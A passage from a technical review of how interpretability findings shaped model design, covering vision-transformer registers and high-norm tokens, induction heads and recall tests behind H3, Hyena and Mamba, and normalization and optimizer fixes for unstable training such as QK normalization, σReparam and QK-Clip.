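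Other researchers have added registers to trained models by training them further. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, keep the original model as a teacher and average its outputs over shifted and flipped copies of an image, which removes most of the artifacts. They then train a copy of the model with registers to reproduce the averaged outputs. This raised a CLIP model's average segmentation score on eight tests from 32.2 to 41.9. They also found artifacts whose vectors were not unusually long, which a norm cutoff would miss.

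Adding registers to a trained model and continuing to train may not be enough to move the outliers out of the image patches. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes how a robotics team added eight registers to a trained image encoder. Early in further training, the registers had hardly changed and the outliers were still in the image patches. The team then moved the outliers by hand, initializing the registers with the position vectors of the affected patches and giving those patches new position vectors. The location of the outliers may therefore become fixed during training, leaving registers added later unused.

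### Five claims tested on other models

Much of the original diagnosis rests on one model, the largest DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) divided the diagnosis into five claims, repeated the tests on that model and extended them to others, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that reduce the image's resolution in stages.

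| Claim | Largest DINOv2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Holds | Fails in DINOv2-L, where some tokens draw heavy attention without a high norm |
| High-norm tokens emerge in large models | Holds | Small models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S have them too |
| They appear on redundant patches | Holds | Holds in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, only weakly in Swin-S, not in PVT-b2 |
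| They hold global rather than local information | Holds | Largely holds in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, not in PVT-b2, mixed in Swin-S |
| Registers remove the artifacts without a loss of accuracy | Holds | Accuracy also holds in the three smaller DINOv2 models; no test outside that family |

The correction about model size is less significant than it looks, because Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models and had compared sizes only within DINOv2. The hierarchical models differ more from the original account. In PVT-b2, a probe classified images less accurately from outliers than from normal tokens (63.5 against 69.3 percent) but identified the outliers' positions without error. In the largest DINOv2, classification was more accurate from outliers than from normal tokens (68.3 against 50.0 percent), but outliers were much worse for finding positions.

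Baxevanakis and colleagues count the top 2 percent of tokens by norm as outliers for these probes, so every model has some by definition. The smallest DINOv2 model has no separate group of high-norm tokens, and its probes classified about equally well from outliers and other tokens, which fits the original account. The test of registers is the weakest part of the study, because only DINOv2 was available with and without them. The versions with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet in all four sizes, but again they came from separate training runs.

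The definition of an outlier matters even more in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that outliers carry texture and background structure, not global information. The paper treats the top 2.37 percent of tokens by norm in layer 8 of DINOv2-small as outliers. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found a distinct group of outliers in that model, so the selected tokens were probably ordinary background patches with somewhat higher norms.

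### Stored information or a constant

The aircraft probe shows that the outliers and registers contain information about the image, but not that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues, who had found that massive activations in language models act as constants, tested whether DINOv2 models use the image information in their registers. At every layer, they replaced each register's vector with its average over 10,000 images, which removed everything specific to the current image. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0 percent, and no smaller model lost more than 0.2 points. They concluded that registers act as learned constants, like the extra key and value they had added to GPT-2.

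Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) explain in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* why researchers might overestimate how much models depend on the content of their registers. When they set the registers of a small DINOv2 model to zero, its accuracy fell from 67.3 to 48.4 percent. But accuracy stayed between 67.0 and 67.8 percent when they replaced the registers with average values, random noise with matching statistics, or the registers of another image. Zeros are unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the disturbance they cause spreads from layer to layer. The tests covered small and base-size models with their weights left unchanged, so registers could matter more after fine-tuning.

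Even so, registers vary somewhat between images. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) reports that the longest register vector in the largest DINOv2 model points in almost the same direction for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few huge coordinates dominate this measure. Normalization shrinks them before attention uses the vector, so smaller coordinates that vary with the image can still affect attention.

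Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a probe to predict an image's average color from its averaged patch vectors. Adding the registers raised the share of variance the probe explained from 0.735 to 0.820. A decoder that received only the four registers recovered some of the color and texture but lost much of the objects and layout.

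These results are compatible if the information in the registers is mostly available elsewhere. For classification, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to the class token and the average patch changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.16 points. Darcet and colleagues were therefore right that these tokens contain global information, but nobody has shown that the model needs a place to store it. Lappe and Giese report a finding that fits this explanation less well. In the largest models, they found that the class token draws mainly on the registers in the last layer, so a clean attention map over the patches can be a poor guide to the output.

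### Whether registers treat the cause

Large norms may be only a symptom. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measure a different fault, which they also find in models without outliers. They find the patch whose output vector is most similar to the class token and check whether it lies inside the box around the main object. Their Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images for which it does.

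With registers, the score of a vision transformer trained on labels fell from 42.7 to 41.5 percent, and OpenCLIP's fell from 39.8 to 37.6 percent. A ResNet, an older type of network that combines neighboring pixels step by step, scored 68.4 percent when trained on labels. DINO has no high-norm patches, but it scored only 45.3 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for a ResNet trained by the same method. Background patches can therefore resemble the image summary without having large vectors, and removing the large vectors did not improve the scores.

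Shi, Yu and Yang call their explanation lazy aggregation. They argue that a model can easily build its summary of an image in background patches, because the training signal concerns the whole image, most patches show background, and attention can carry information from the object to any patch. When they masked the half of the patches most similar to the class token, accuracy did not fall, so the model did not need those patches' own pixels. Masking the least similar patches instead reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. The Point-in-Box score was also low from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's outliers appeared only after a third of training.

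Two experiments tested the explanation by making it harder for information to reach the background. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small vision transformer raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 percent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Using larger patches, which reduces the number of background tokens, raised the score from 44 to 52 percent and lowered accuracy from 62 to 55 percent. Both results fit the explanation, though each change also affects much else in the model.

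In Shi, Yu and Yang's own redesign, LaSt-ViT, the model computes each coordinate of its summary by averaging only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter. They chose this method because they expect object patches to have smoother vectors than background patches. The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 percent for the model trained on labels and from 44.5 to 69.7 percent for DINO, and the high norms disappeared. At the best settings, ImageNet accuracy did not fall. In a model trained on captions, for instance, it went from 55.8 to 56.2 percent. On VOC 2007, DINO with this change located objects in 64.4 percent of images, compared with 61.9 percent for LOST with ordinary DINO features.

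These results are compatible with the gains that Darcet and colleagues reported. LOST compares patches with each other, while the Point-in-Box score compares them with the class token, and DINO does very well on LOST but poorly on the Point-in-Box score. Registers can therefore repair the patch features that LOST needs and still leave the class token similar to background patches. Shi, Yu and Yang compare their method with registers only on their own Point-in-Box score, so it is unclear which would help DINOv2 more at finding objects.

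Patch features can also deteriorate for other reasons. *DINOv3* reports that patch norms stayed stable throughout training with registers, but that in long runs the similarities between patches became less consistent and results on detailed tasks such as segmentation declined. To counter this, the paper adds a training objective, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the same model.

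## Induction heads and the design of state-space layers

Attention sinks and high-norm patches are by-products of training, and the redesigns that followed moved them to where they do no harm. Induction heads, by contrast, are useful because they let a model copy from earlier text. State-space layers were much worse at this than attention, so several designers tried to build the ability into them.

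### The two-head circuit

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. In a text of the form A B … A, the model uses two heads in different layers to predict that B comes next. For instance, if "Dursley" follows "Mrs" and "Mrs" then appears again, the model predicts "Dursley".

The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it copies information about A into the residual stream, so B's vector now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. The induction head, in the later layer, computes its keys from this information about the preceding token. At the second A, its query matches the key at B's position, and it attends mostly there. The value vector at that position encodes B, so the head's output makes B more likely as the next token.

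A single attention layer cannot do this because the score between two tokens depends only on their own vectors. The score cannot reflect what came before B unless an earlier head has written that into B's vector.

The circuit works even for tokens that never occurred together in training, because it doesn't store specific word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this property to identify induction heads in larger models, whose weights are too complicated to analyze directly. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy and made the model more likely to predict it.

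### Evidence from training, redesign and ablation

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error) early in training, grew to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that perplexity is about a third lower at the later token. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them and developed little in-context learning.

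Individual predictions changed as expected. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it:

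k_j ← σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_(j−1)

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence is that almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models. They had no ablations for their largest models, and they rate the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational. They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test and match words between English, French and German, which makes a broader role for induction heads plausible.

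### H3

Fu and colleagues set out to explain why state-space models were worse than transformers at language. They turned the induction head into two tests. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence and again at the end, and the model must return the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees key-value pairs and then one of the keys, as in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and must return that key's value, here 2. They trained two-layer models on each task, with these accuracies in percent:

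| Layer type | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space layers. From their failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that such layers lacked two abilities: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They built a layer with a component for each, H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos":

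output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three learned projections of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state-space layer whose matrix A moves every entry of the state down one place, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b] and the state holds the most recent inputs. SSM_diag has a diagonal A and can hold a value for the rest of the sequence.

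Fu and colleagues set weights by hand to solve associative recall with four keys and four values, using a separate head for each key. The table below shows a simplified version of the head for key a processing "a 3 b 1 a". K and Q are 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise, and V is the digit, or 0 for a letter.

| Quantity | a | 3 | b | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
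| SSM_shift(K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSM_diag of that product | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shift delays the signal for a by one step, so it coincides with the 3 and lets only that digit through. The diagonal layer, which here adds up its inputs, keeps the 3. When a appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the 3. The shift corresponds to the previous-token head, and the multiplication by Q corresponds to the induction head's match between query and key. But an induction head can compare any two tokens directly, whereas this construction needs a separate head for every key.

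Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

The hybrid result only weakly supports H3's design, because Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers. Once a model has some attention, the components that Fu and colleagues added for recall seem to make little difference. Without attention, H3 also did poorly on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With 125 million parameters and no examples in the prompt, it averaged 40.4 percent, against 53.9 for the hybrid and 50.8 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size.

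The finding almost certainly prompted this redesign. Fu and colleagues wrote that research on the mechanistic basis of transformers had "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". They also drew on other sources, including linear attention, which the multiplications come from. Linear attention is an older variant of attention that drops the softmax and keeps a running sum of key-value products instead of storing every key and value.

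### Hyena and the limits of easy tests

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalized H3. Its layer alternates multiplications with long convolutions. Like a state-space layer with fixed matrices, a convolution sums earlier inputs with weights that depend on how far back each input is. H3 corresponds to a Hyena layer with two rounds of multiplication and convolution. In Hyena, a small feed-forward network can generate the convolution weights, so they need not take the state-space form.

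Poli, Massaroli and colleagues guided their design with a set of reasoning tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They used these tasks to identify three properties of attention worth keeping: its mixing weights depend on the input, its parameter count does not grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two positions. They also extended the layer's form from two rounds to any number, an idea they trace to fast algorithms for multiplying structured matrices rather than to interpretability.

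On associative recall with a vocabulary of 30 and sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 percent and H3 scored 0.6 percent. On the Pile, a large text collection, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer, and needed about 20 percent less computation to train. Solving recall seemed to have closed the gap with transformers in language modeling.

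Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that it had not. They trained 17 models on the same data, with a stronger transformer as the baseline, and sorted the models' predictions by whether recall could help. A token counted as a recall case if it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the text but was rare in the training data. The table gives perplexities on the Pile for models of about 360 million parameters.

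| Model | All tokens | Recall cases | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

Recall cases made up 6.4 percent of tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between attention models and those built from convolutions and multiplications. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on recall cases than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

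The earlier tests had not revealed this because they were too easy. They required the model to recall only one value, always at the end of the sequence, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text requires many recalls at unpredictable positions, from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which a model is given key-value pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then recall the values for several keys in any order. Attention solved the task with vectors of 64 numbers at every sequence length they tried. H3, Hyena and similar models needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

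Their explanation is that a convolution's weights depend only on distance, while the distance between a key and its repetition varies from text to text. Their experiments with hybrids support this. A simple convolutional model of about 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 11.01. Perplexity improved to 9.54 when three layers applied attention only to tokens that had occurred before, and worsened to 12.94 when those layers applied it to randomly chosen tokens.

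*Zoology* draws less on interpretability than H3 does. Its main result comes from sorting prediction errors, which doesn't require examining a model's internals. The paper cites Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues for the view that recall predicts in-context learning, but it traces associative recall to research from 1969. According to *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), recall tests also informed a later architecture called Based. Based alternates convolutions over a few neighboring tokens with linear attention.

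### Mamba's selection mechanism

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reached a similar diagnosis by a different argument. They regard a sequence model's task as compressing the text so far into a small state, which requires deciding what to keep. A state-space layer with fixed matrices treats every token alike. Mamba computes its matrices from the current input u_i:

x_i = A_i x_(i−1) + B_i u_i

y_i = C_i x_i

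The layer computes A_i = exp(Δ_i A), where A is a fixed matrix and the step size Δ_i depends on the input. The step size also scales B_i. Suppose the state is a single number and A = −1. With Δ_i = 0.01, the layer keeps 99 percent of the old state and gives the new token a weight of about 0.01. With Δ_i = 5, it keeps less than 1 percent and gives the new token a weight of about 0.99. Through this mechanism, which Gu and Dao call selection, the model can learn to skip filler words and store a name.

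Gu and Dao motivate selection with two tasks. The first is the induction task, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues. The second, selective copying, adapts an older test for sequence models. In it, a model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the noise between them. Gu and Dao also link the formula for the step size to the gates of earlier recurrent networks.

The Mamba paper therefore partly supports Orgad and colleagues' statement that induction heads directly influenced Mamba. Gu and Dao took from interpretability a task that defines a behavior, but they do not present their layer as a copy of the two-head circuit. They knew the earlier work firsthand, since Dao was a lead author of the H3 paper and Gu had discussed H3's architecture with its designers.

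Mamba also uses part of H3's design. Gu and Dao describe their block as combining H3's design with a feed-forward block, and Mamba applies a short convolution, four tokens wide by default, before each state-space step. They call the equivalent part of H3 "a standard local convolution", which the H3 paper frames as a "shift-SSM". *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the same sequence in Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, which forms a local memory and then updates its state with a decay factor that depends on the input.

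Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens. Gu and Dao report that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on language, which no earlier model with a fixed-size state had done.

### Small tests as a design method

By 2024, the tests had become a way to screen candidate architectures. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) assembled a screening set of small tasks on which models can be trained in minutes. The set includes multi-query recall, recall with noise between the pairs, recall with keys and values several tokens long, and selective copying.

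Interpretability researchers had also observed that early attention layers often gather information from several tokens at one position, where feed-forward blocks then decode it. Poli, Thomas and colleagues based one of the tasks, compression, on this finding. The model must encode a random sequence in a single token's vector so that a feed-forward network can reconstruct it.

"Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures" (Poli et al., 2024) reports training more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to check whether small synthetic tests predict performance at scale. Architectures that scored higher on the tests tended to have lower perplexity for a given amount of computation, especially within the same family. Hybrids of different layer types did best, with up to 20 percent lower perplexity than the best transformer, convolutional and recurrent models.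 The correlation makes the tests useful for discarding weak designs early, but it does not show that a design that passes a test uses the mechanism that inspired it.

### Which models use induction

Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models of seven types on associative recall, with a vocabulary of 8,192 and 32 pairs per sequence. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the correct answer is 3. The researchers replaced the first C with another token, which removed the information needed to answer. Then, at one position at a time, they restored the vector entering the second layer to its value from the original sequence and checked whether the correct answer came back.

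If restoring the vector at the value, 3, is enough to bring back the answer, the first layer has already recorded there that C came before it, which is induction as Elhage and colleagues described it. If the answer returns only when the vector at the final C is restored, the first layer has done the whole lookup, which Arora, Rathi and colleagues call direct retrieval. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with vectors of 256 numbers.

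| Model | Original sequence | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

BaseConv is the simple convolutional model from *Zoology*, and DeltaNet is another alternative to standard attention. Attention and Based use induction across two layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the lookup in a single layer, as does Hyena, though less successfully.

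H3, the layer with a component for each step of the mechanism, had a probability of a correct answer below 2 percent at all five vector lengths tested, although it had scored 99.8 percent on Fu and colleagues' version of the task, which had a vocabulary of ten. This agrees with the diagnosis in *Zoology*. The hand-built solution suggests a reason, since it uses a separate head for each key, which is practical for four keys but hardly for thousands. Fu and colleagues had shown that their layer could express the mechanism, but this does not guarantee that it can do so efficiently or that training will find it.

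Mamba learned the task when its short convolution had a width of two or more, but failed when the width was one, which excludes the previous token, or when there was no convolution. The Based architecture also failed when Arora, Rathi and colleagues replaced its short convolution with a long one.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten trained models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution in the first layer carried information about a key forward to the next key in the sequence. In "A 2 C 3", for example, the vector at C receives information about both A and 2. The state-space component then does the retrieval. They conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, but within a single layer and with the association stored in an unusual place. That conclusion depends on the level of detail examined and on a definition of induction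 that requires only an association step followed by a retrieval step.

In this task, Mamba relies on its short convolution to associate each token with the one before it, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. Olsson and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a single attention layer can perform induction if each token's key is mixed with the previous token's key, and Fu and colleagues had built a shift into H3 for the same purpose. Gu and Dao's argument for Mamba concerns selection, but selection was not enough without the convolution. Hyena also has a convolution and did much worse, so a convolution alone is not enough either. Mamba probably needs both, though the architectures differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it. It is also uncertain how much the research on induction heads influenced Mamba's use of a convolution, because short convolutions were already common.

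The results show that copying a mechanism into an architecture is different from training a model for the behavior the mechanism produces. H3's design copied the steps, but the model could not do the task at a realistic vocabulary size. Mamba's designers aimed for the behavior instead, and during training the model learned a version of the mechanism that nobody had specified.

The way a model solves recall also changes with the task. Arora, Rathi and colleagues devised a harder test, Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value are linked grammatically but need not be adjacent, like "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". Mamba was the best or joint best model at every vector length. Even without its convolution, it reached 93.4 percent with vectors of 256 numbers, compared with 92.2 for Based. It also solved this task differently, storing the association at the value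 in one layer and retrieving it in the next, as a transformer does. These are all small models trained on artificial data, but Bick and colleagues, whom the paper cites, have observed induction-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on ordinary text, where keys and values are seldom as close together as in the recall tests that shaped these designs.

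## Normalization and optimizer changes made after inspecting unstable training

Researchers found attention sinks and induction heads in models that worked well, but engineers have also looked inside models whose training was failing. The loss can fall for weeks and then jump, sometimes recovering (a loss spike) and sometimes climbing until the run is ruined (divergence). Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, often prevents this but slows training. Some teams have instead looked for the internal quantity that went wrong first, then changed the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates).

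### Attention logits that keep growing

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, describe unstable training in a model with 8 billion parameters. Its loss fell normally at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. The attention logits, the scores that enter the softmax, had passed 50,000, so the softmax gave nearly all the weight to a single token.

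Large logits make an attention head very sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose two tokens have logits of 221 and 219, which give them 88 and 12 percent of the attention. If an update lowers the first logit by 2 percent, the shares become 8 and 92 percent. Logits of 11 and 9 give the same initial shares, but lowering the first logit by 2 percent still leaves the first token with 86 percent.

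Dehghani and colleagues adopted a remedy that they credit to Gilmer and colleagues, QK normalization, which rescales the query and key vectors to a standard size before the head takes their dot product:

s_ij = Norm(q_i) · Norm(k_j) / √d

With a head size of d = 128, queries and keys of length 50 allow logits of up to 50 × 50 / √128, or about 221. Normalization gives each vector a length of √128, so if the gain (a learned factor that multiplies the normalized vector) is 1, no logit can exceed 128 / √128, or about 11.3. The head can still focus sharply, because a token with a logit of 11.3 gets almost 99 percent of the attention when a thousand others have logits of 0.

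With QK normalization, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged. Earlier vision transformers had needed lower learning rates as they grew, but with this change training stayed stable at a rate of 0.001 for every size tested. The benefit grew with model size, probably because of the higher learning rate.

The team inspected the model to rescue a run and narrowed the fault to one operation, but did not learn why the logits grew. After the remedy had been found, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) investigated the cause by reproducing the failure in small models at high learning rates. The results suggest that the logits grow because the queries and keys get longer, rather than because they point more nearly in the same direction. The paper's hypothesis is that a logit depends on the product of two weight matrices, so if both grow tenfold,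 the logit grows a hundredfold.

QK normalization sets a firm limit only if the gains stay small. With a gain of 3 on both queries and keys, the limit of 11.3 rises to about 102. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model that makes predictions from tables, describes this problem. The learned factors that scale the model's logits kept growing after its developers added QK normalization, and the gains could compound that growth. The released model has no such gains. It has one learned scaling coefficient per head, which weight decay steadily pulls toward zero to discourage growth. The report adds that some heads may benefit from concentrating on a few relevant rows, so growth can also occur in a healthy run.

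### Entropy collapse

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, studied the same kind of failure through the spread of attention. They measured it by the entropy of the weights,

Ent(a_i) = − Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

which is 0 when one token gets everything and log T when T tokens share equally, or about 4.6 for 100 tokens. In image classification, translation and speech recognition, unstable training and very low entropy appeared together. When they doubled the default learning rate of a vision transformer, the entropy in all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

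One experiment tested whether low entropy causes instability by suddenly multiplying all of a vision transformer's attention logits by ten, which concentrates the attention. Making this change at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, sharply reduced entropy in the first layer and made training unstable, because the loss became so steeply curved that the updates overshot. At epoch 50, the same change reduced entropy less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one.

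They also proved how low the entropy can go. Let σ be the spectral norm of the combined key and query matrices (the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector), multiplied by a similar measure of the input. Then

Ent(a_i) ≥ log(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ √(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

where β = exp(−σ √(T/(T − 1))). For 100 tokens, the minimum is about 2.5 at σ = 5 but only 0.05 at σ = 10, so a modest growth in the weights can permit a collapse.

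Their remedy, σReparam, replaces every weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / ‖W‖) W

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and γ is a single learned number. The matrix can still reach any size, but only through γ, which changes gradually. An ordinary vision transformer diverged in seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam and no normalization before its blocks, it trained in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4 percent. The learned number is important. In a tuned setup, σReparam reached 82.2 percent, compared with 69.8 for a version that fixed the spectral norm at 1.

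The experiment with the logits is good evidence that a sudden concentration of attention can destabilize training. The success of σReparam is weaker evidence for this, because the method changes every matrix in the network, including those outside attention. Concentrated attention can also be normal, since previous-token heads and heads with a strong sink both put most of their weight on one token. Zhai and colleagues averaged entropy over heads and positions, so they identified how training fails but not what the collapsing heads had been computing.

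### Clipping the weights in Kimi K2

Kimi K2 is a language model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. Its developers used Muon, an optimizer that improves a model more per training token than the standard Adam. But in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention logits soon passed 1,000. The Kimi Team (2025) explains in *Kimi K2* that it could not use QK normalization because the model's form of attention caches compressed vectors and never fully builds the keys at runtime.

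The team devised QK-Clip, which acts on the weights. After each update, it checks the largest logit S that each head produced in the batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it rescales that head's query and key matrices:

W_q ← √(τ/S) W_q

W_k ← √(τ/S) W_k

With τ = 100 and S = 400, both matrices shrink by half, and the same vectors would produce a logit of 100. For the parts of the key that several heads share, the method adjusts only the queries. Training then continues, and the finished model computes attention in the ordinary way. QK normalization, by contrast, remains part of the model, which affects how researchers can analyze its circuits.

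In Kimi K2, the largest logits rose quickly to 100, stayed there for a while and then declined. Over the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of heads exceeded the clipping threshold, and after that QK-Clip was inactive. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The team did not train a model of this size without clipping, so nobody knows whether one would have failed. In a model with 3 billion parameters, clipping at a much stricter threshold of 30 hardly changed the loss. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip for the same problem with Muon.

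The Kimi Team also offers a hypothesis about why Muon makes logits explode. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. An Adam update usually has a few large singular values and many small ones. Muon makes an update's singular values all equal, so the update is more likely to reinforce a direction in which the weight matrix already stretches strongly. The growth compounds because a logit depends on both the query and the key matrix. The team had found that Muon spreads the singular values of weight matrices more evenly, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but it did not test the rest.

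A threshold that catches logits growing out of control can also catch logits that are large for a good reason. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the largest logit of every head in a trained model and found the highest values in attention-sink heads, where they came from learned biases in the queries and keys. Fine-tuning left the maximum within 1 percent of its original value, so the logits were not exploding. Clipping harmed the paper's method by distorting the difference between the teacher model's weights and the student's, which the method relies on. Rescaling the teacher along with the student avoided this distortion.

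### Normalization inside Mamba layers

State-space models contain a product that resembles an attention logit. A Mamba layer computes two vectors from each token, B for writing to the state and C for reading from it. An earlier token's effect on the output therefore depends on the product of its B and the current token's C. No softmax limits this product, so if both vectors double in size, the earlier token's contribution quadruples.

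*Jamba* (Lieber et al., 2024) describes a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained smoothly, but the largest, with 52 billion, had large loss spikes. The team traced the spikes to very large values inside the Mamba layers and added RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square value, to the internal activations. The spikes stopped, though the evidence is one pair of training curves, and the paper does not explain why the values grew.

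In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) describe unpredictable loss spikes in a 7-billion-parameter pure Mamba model. The spikes got worse at higher learning rates. They added RMSNorm after B, C and the step size Δ, which determines how much of the old state is kept. In their experiments this appeared more stable than Mamba-2's single RMSNorm before the layer's final projection, but they give no figures for the comparison. They do not mention looking at activations themselves. They adopted a fix that others had found by inspection, and they cite Jamba's similar design and the growing use of extra normalization in transformers.

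*Mamba-3* (2026) applies the QK normalization used in Transformers to a state-space model by normalizing B and C, and it uses the names "BC normalization" and "QK normalization" interchangeably. This also stabilized large runs, so Mamba-3 could drop the RMSNorm later in the block that Mamba-2 had added for stability.

Large activations don't always destabilize training. In *Jamba-1.5* (2024), activations for certain tokens in some feed-forward experts and in the last Mamba layers gradually reached 4 million, with no visible harm to the run. They were a problem only for later use, because some software for running compressed models stores activations in a format that cannot exceed about 64,000. The developers added a small penalty on the mean square of the activations, which reduced the maximum to between 2,000 and 3,000 almost at once. Evaluations in the narrower format then gave the same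 results as before, so the developers could remove the large values without knowing what they did.

### States that fail beyond the training length

A state-space model can in principle process a text of any length, but many fail on texts longer than those in training. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes this to memory overload. In Mamba-2, values in the state explode on long texts because the state accumulates contributions from all earlier tokens. Values in the layer's short convolution, which holds only the last four tokens, remain much more stable. *Stuffed Mamba* argues that models trained on longer texts learn to forget more reliably, which avoids the overload.

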